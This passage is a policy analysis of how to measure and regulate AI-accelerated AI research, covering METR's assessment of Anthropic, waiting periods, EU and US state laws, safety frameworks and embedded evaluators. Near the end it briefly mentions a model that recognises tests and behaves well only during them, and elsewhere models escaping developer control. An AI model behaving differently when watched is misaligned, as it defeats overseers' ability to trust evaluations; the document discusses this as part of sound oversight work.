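To apply the floor, Anterola and colleagues need a measure of progress. They choose the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The index can keep rising as long as some of the benchmarks remain difficult. The test needs only the speed of the rise, so it can tolerate some gaps in what the benchmarks cover.

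The second step is to fit a trend to a developer's past scores, using a baseline period that stays fixed. If progress sped up by 40 per cent every year, comparing each year with the one before would always give a ratio of 1.4, even after three years, when progress would be 2.7 times as fast as at the start.

The third step compares a new frontier model with an earlier one from the same developer:

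rate = (new score − earlier score) ÷ years between the two releases

The model crosses the floor if this rate is at least five times the baseline and the releases are at least three months apart. If a developer releases models more often than that, the comparison goes back to an older model. Ideally, each model would be dated from when staff could first use it, because a developer could otherwise lower its rate by delaying a release.

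Anterola and colleagues try this on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, a gain of 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 a year. For the baseline they take the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 a year. The recent rate is 2.7 times the baseline, well short of five times.

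The ratio is above two, however, so on this calculation alone Mythos Preview would have passed the rate part of Anthropic's test. But the result depends heavily on the starting model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 138 in February 2025, so Anthropic had gained only 7 points in the nine months before Opus 4.5. Measured from 3.7 Sonnet, the rate up to Mythos Preview is 20.6 points a year, or 1.3 times the baseline. A developer that could choose its starting model after seeing the scores could report either figure.

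### How much data a doubling needs

On Epoch's index, take a baseline of about 15 points a year, so that a doubling means about 30. After m months, a developer has gained 1.25m points at the normal rate and 2.5m at double speed. Scores can shift when Epoch adds models or benchmarks. If each score can move by up to a point, the gain between two models can be wrong by 2 points, and the two rates are certain to be distinguishable only when

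2.5m − 2 > 1.25m + 2

which takes just over three months.

This is optimistic, because progress arrives in jumps. If a model can also score up to 3 points above or below a smooth trend, the measured gain can be off by 8 points and the wait grows to almost 13 months. Fitting a line through several models would shorten the wait, but developers finish only a few frontier models a year. With the same errors, a fivefold rate can be distinguished from the baseline in just over three months. OpenAI's level is easier to verify than Anthropic's, but mainly because progress has to speed up much more to reach it.

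### Why the indicators disagree

The most thorough attempt to measure the rate so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic has also published figures of its own. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the share of code written by Claude, and a September post on the pace of AI development gives the share of research led by Claude.

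| Indicator | Result | Date | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code accepted into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads" | 26%, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Speed-up that staff reported in their own work | About 12 times | October 2026 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
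| Acceleration of progress, from leading indicators | Less than 2 times | August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Acceleration of progress on Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | October 2026 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The code figure is so high partly because it counts only one kind of work. Take a project in which coding fills 40 of 100 days, and people spend the rest choosing ideas, waiting for training runs and interpreting results. If Claude makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64 days, a speed-up of about 1.6. Even if the coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.7. Thomas Kwa, who has tried to infer researchers' speed-up from Anthropic's code output, notes that code output has a similar ceiling if the other work is a strict bottleneck. Faster coding also lets people test ideas they would previously have skipped, many of which are presumably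 worse.

The 26 per cent is a share of the work, and Claude's share of the useful findings could be much smaller or much larger. Humans supervise Claude even on the projects it leads. Outsiders have another reason for caution because Anthropic relies on its own models as raters.

Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the twelvefold figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one straightforward reading, even a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it, including meetings and thinking. The post's author thinks this very unlikely. METR gave the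 polls little weight because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

The benchmark index comes closest to measuring what the threshold covers, but it is imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up since. Most of the benchmark tasks have easily checked answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

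METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That would fall short of a threshold requiring AI alone to double the pace, but Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling.

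### Good engineering, rejected papers

The share of research work that AI agents do can differ widely from the share of their results that researchers accept. Suppose a developer gives AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents write all the code and run all the experiments, but the researchers who wrote the papers read both sets of results and reject them.

The agents would score a complete success on the amount of code written by AI, even though they produced no acceptable papers. Building and running experiments is only part of research, and a measure of code can't show whether the agents chose good experiments or drew sound conclusions from them.

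But two rejections would be very little evidence. Even if agents could satisfy the authors 70 per cent of the time, they would fail twice in a row about one time in eleven. Agents that can't produce a good paper alone may also still save a researcher weeks, and METR thinks most of the acceleration at Anthropic comes about this way. Two rejections would therefore be better evidence against full automation than against a doubling.

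### A measure that arrives late

The measured rate of progress changes only after people have used a model, built another with its help and tested the result. If a model doubles the pace of research from 1 January and its successor takes four months to build, the first sign appears in May. If the threshold is a full year at double speed, nobody can confirm that it has been met until the following January, when the developer has already made two years' progress at the old pace.

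Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their test is backward-looking in this way. They think the delay makes the floor conservative, and so easier for every developer to accept. That is a fair argument for a minimum standard, but the delay also means the floor gives no early warning.

In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

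On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. If it had done so by 15 July, the finding came almost four months late, and the company, working at double speed, would have made nearly eight months of ordinary progress in the meantime. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had already admitted that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

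Outsiders learn even later, because the company may not release its best models. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed.

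Anthropic's rule allows for the delay because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. The November finding used the "expect" condition, based on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the finding concerned where the research is heading rather than that model alone.

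A developer that acts on an expectation can act in time, but nobody outside can check the expectation without seeing the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when it expects it. Anthropic also removed from METR's public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is serious for a threshold meant to guard against acceleration, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

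Some outsiders had reached the same conclusion earlier by a different method. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two, so it leaves open whether the threshold was crossed. A warning level of 1.4 would have been easier to apply, because the whole interval from that method lies above it. Anthropic suggested in February that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder responses.

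Anthropic doesn't have to stop if it meets the threshold. It plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including a strong argument that even insiders with full access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to adopt these measures unilaterally.

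### Waiting without measuring

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precaution that doesn't depend on an estimate of the rate. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Business Standard describes the waiting period as experimental. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, which is relevant to proposals for a legal speed limit, and said Anthropic might extend its own period over time.

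The end of a training run triggers the wait, so the developer doesn't need a baseline, a benchmark or a theory of what caused the acceleration. The rule also applies before the new model has sped up any research, whereas a measured rate would show the speedup months later.

A 14-day wait would slow research only a little at the current pace. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 60 days, and each makes research 20 per cent faster than the one before. Staff can keep using the old model during the wait, so they lose only the extra 20 per cent for 14 days, or about 4 per cent of the work they would have done in those 60 days. But if a new model made research three times as fast and its successor was due in 20 days, they would lose almost half of the work. The rule therefore slows a developer most when progress is fastest. It also limits how many times a year one model can help build the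 next, to about 26 with a 14-day wait and between four and six with Amodei's longer one.

Anthropic still has to judge which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities. An experiment on how a model reasons, for example, could serve both safety and capability. A series of small improvements might also avoid the wait altogether if none of them counted as a new frontier model.

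Anthropic's two-week wait before using a model in research doesn't make the model safe to use afterwards. Business Standard notes that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. The wait gives Anthropic's staff time to look for problems, but the company doesn't appear to have published what result would make them extend it.

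## Laws, audits and outside checks

No law requires Anthropic's waiting period, so the company chose its length and can shorten it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on severe AI risks, but these mostly require developers to set their own levels, so a company can obey the law and still accept a great deal of risk.

### Tiers and safety margins in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and limit "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model. Developers must show that they comply, either by signing a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers these risks.

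Each signatory writes a framework that divides its risks into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, and explain its assumptions. Suppose a developer expects to pass its next cyber tier in four to eight months, and the safeguards take six months to build. It should start building them now, even if no test result has come near the tier.

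The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The margin must cover tests that understate the model's ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't specify how large it should be. For example, a tier might begin when a model can complete 50-hour tasks. If the tests show only 80 per cent of the model's ability, and better tools could later add 25 per cent, a measured result of 32 hours could mean 50 in practice (32 ÷ 0.8 × 1.25), so the developer should act at 32.

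Signatories also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a date or an amount of training computation. At a minimum, they carry out a full assessment before a model goes on the market. If the risks aren't acceptable, they add safeguards and assess the risks again. They must record what changed and why whenever they change the framework, so the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can see when a company has loosened a level.

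The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. That is large enough to matter, but the signatory initially decides which risks are acceptable. So to punish a developer that kept to lax tiers, the Commission would probably have to show that the tiers did not meet the Act's requirements.

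### What counts as a catastrophe in American state law

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses much the same figures. Business Standard notes that both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. However, developers choose most of the levels in those frameworks, and California lets them set several tiers of capability threshold without requiring more than one.

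The figures define how severe a disaster must be but don't limit how likely it may be. A developer that sees a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 people has a catastrophic risk to manage, and one that sees a 1 in 1,000 chance may have one too, but neither law specifies what probability is too high.

The figures also don't limit expected harm, although Anterola and colleagues borrowed the $1 billion for that purpose. A thousand separate ransom attacks costing $4 million each do $4 billion of damage, but none is a catastrophe under California's definition. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster is clearly a catastrophic risk, yet its expected harm is $500 million a year, half of the $1 billion reference line.

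*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. If a week's delay to a release costs a developer $50 million, a $1 million fine gives it little financial reason to wait, though bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

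Fines for broken promises also give developers a reason to promise less. xAI's current framework, for example, requires only that risks be "acceptable" for a release, a standard that is much harder to violate than a numerical limit. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main policy, which thezvi takes as evidence that developers will write one document for the law and another "for real". If so, the fines may not cover the most ambitious commitments.

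Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An audit makes it harder for a developer to ignore a level it has written down. But an auditor who checks a company only against its own framework can give it a clean report even if the framework promises very little. At the 2026 pace of releases, several generations of models will come out before the first audit.

### A secret threshold for cyberattacks

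The US government is setting its own threshold for models' hacking ability, but keeping it secret. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, requires federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring that ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

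A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early, for example to protect critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary, so the threshold is not a tripwire. The order also rules out using the process to create a licensing requirement.

Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that government officials had discussed making approval mandatory and that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because developers could complete the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).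 He also wrote that the framework should cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", but nobody outside the process can tell how large a step that is. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework by early August.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps developers from training a model on the test questions, which makes a good score more believable.

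But the order doesn't require an unclassified report to Congress or give the government's auditors a role. Hickok objects that researchers and journalists can't find out where the threshold is, how the agencies set it, or whether they apply it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, act as assessors. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

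That would help, and the agencies could publish much of the rest without giving attackers anything useful. They could keep the test questions secret but publish how many models they had tested, how many had reached the threshold, how often repeated tests gave different answers, and whether they had changed the threshold. Currently, the public would have no way of knowing if the NSA raised the threshold to spare a favoured company a review.

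### How much the frameworks promise

Much depends on what the developers' own documents commit them to. Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of twelve frameworks in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave reasons, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

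Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, meaning safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
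| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation, including risk tolerance and thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 51% |

A developer could therefore score almost three times the median by adopting practices that its rivals already use. This would help least with thresholds, where even the best practices reach only 28 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" without giving any measurable condition.

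The scores call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues measure companies against the framework by Campos and colleagues, and some of the same people worked on both, so a developer with a sound but different approach might score badly. They also check only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A company could therefore raise its score by writing a longer document, and one with careful staff and a short policy would look worse than it is. Several frameworks have also changed since the first assessment. The low scores on risk tolerance are still believable because anyone can check whether a framework contains a figure.

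### What an outsider needs to check a commitment

Suppose the developer in the jailbreak example, with levels at 2 and 20 breaches in 200 attempts, announces that it has met its milestone. To check this, an outsider first has to know that the developer set those levels before the test. The developer can show this by publishing a dated copy of the levels or giving one to a regulator.

If the levels have to stay secret, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that lists them. Changing even one character produces a different code, so an inspector who later sees the document can confirm that nobody has altered it since the hash was published. The NSA could also publish a hash of its cyber threshold.

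The outsider also needs to see every attempt and answer, including those from abandoned tests. The published total of 2 breaches wouldn't show whether two earlier tests had found 11 and 7, or whether the developer had dismissed eight other breaches as harmless. Some answers could contain weapons instructions, so the public might see only the counts while a vetted inspector reads the rest.

A named person must then be responsible for the decision. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar role. If a safety team recommends a halt and the chief executive overrules it, outsiders should be able to learn who made that choice and why.

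A commitment needs to specify a consequence at each level, including the middle zone. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so a developer can comply by briefly considering a pause and then carrying on. A rule such as "Nobody outside the company gets access until a repeat test finds 2 breaches or fewer" is much easier to check, because a regulator could compare it with the records of who used the model.

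### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within a developer, ideally with much the same access as its employees. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting them (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), and OpenAI followed.

An evaluator who is at the developer all year can see things that a yearly audit may miss. Suppose a developer runs 60 safety tests in a year and misreports three of them. An auditor who checks 10 at random has a 43 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three, and would have to check 30 to raise that to 88 per cent. The evaluator can watch the tests as they happen, and may also hear staff arguing over whether a result counts, which an auditor would not learn from the final report.

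According to thezvi, the companies are doing useful things but haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. That concern is legitimate, since an evaluator who moved to a rival could take valuable secrets along. Companies can also limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it made cuts to METR's public report.

A developer that can end an evaluator's access has some influence over what the evaluator reports. One remedy would be to let evaluators publish their verdict on each level (reached, not reached or unresolved) without the company's approval, and send the evidence only to a regulator. This would reveal little about how the model works, and the company couldn't suppress an awkward result. Evaluators still couldn't stop a release, so the verdict would need to trigger a consequence set in advance.

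### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals for common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his "an early outline" of legislation for frontier AI and bases it on five principles, which Mynavi News sets out in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test and audit the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Embedded evaluators and Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would become compulsory, and an agency could extend the waiting period.

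The fifth principle would give an if-then commitment the force of law. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, it would have to meet a matching standard of safety and security, and the authorities could stop its training or deployment if it didn't. This would fix the weakness in SB 53, under which a developer chooses the levels and judges the results. It would also remove the escape clause for competition, at least within one country. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

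In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, alongside the safeguards they want at each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

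The relative limit is a new idea, but nobody knows how to measure it. Perplexity, which Altman and Brockman favour alongside other tests, can rank one model against another, but no score obviously marks a model as twice as smart as a person. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of how far AI may exceed people before it should face restrictions, and that governments would still have to work out enforcement. Altman and Brockman accept that any standard will need some judgement, but they don't say who should exercise it. Amodei's proposal is more complete on this point because it would give public authorities the power to say no.

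Some critics consider both proposals too weak. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. His objection seems right about the waiting period, since a developer could still build several generations of models a year. It is less clearly right about the fifth principle, which would let an authority stop a model whose safeguards had fallen behind.

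Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, likes many of the ideas but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, so Anthropic may soon have a chance to show that it will fight for them.

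### Do fixed levels age, shut out rivals or invite gaming?

One threshold in the AI Act is already becoming outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which only a handful of models had exceeded when the law was adopted. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. If the computing power used to train the leading models triples every year, a fixed threshold that only the leading model reaches today will, in three years, cover models trained with one twenty-seventh of the computing power of the leading model at that time. Lawfare raises a similar concern that legal definitions of AI may not fit future models.

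Such limits age quickly because they stand in for being at the frontier, which moves. A level that describes harm lasts longer, because a model that can guide a novice to a biological weapon will be just as dangerous in 2030 unless defences improve. Legislators could therefore put the harms in the law and let an agency update the tests and computing limits. The Code's drafters suggest a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. An agency under pressure might use an update to loosen a level, so it should have to publish its reasons, as signatories of the Code do.

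A rule can also favour large firms because they can afford to comply. A $2 million audit costs 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 4 per cent for a start-up with $50 million. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also argues that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator in check.

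Exemptions address the concern about cost fairly well. SB 53 applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the Code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies, and Amodei's principles cover only companies at or near the frontier. But an exemption based on revenue alone would be a mistake if training a dangerous model became cheap enough for a small company. The government could then pay for those companies' tests. Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to address, and is another reason to publish levels and decisions wherever secrecy isn't essential.

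Gaming is the most serious of these problems. A developer can train a model on the kinds of questions it expects testers to ask, pick convenient assumptions or hide a bad result in a long report. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company would find hard to game. Outside testers with secret questions make gaming harder, as do evaluators who see the unpublished results. Neither can do much about a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them.

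Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, whose essay Common Dreams quotes, see a problem beyond dishonesty. They argue that scientists don't know how to judge a model's future dangers reliably, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a strong argument against treating approval as proof of safety, but a weaker one against letting regulators refuse it, because a bad test result can be convincing even when a good one isn't. A law can give regulators that power without treating approval as proof of safety if it makes developers prove their case before they pass a threshold and leaves them liable for harm afterwards. Amodei supports such liability, and holds that a company should pay for harm it caused through lack of reasonable care even if it complied with every rule.
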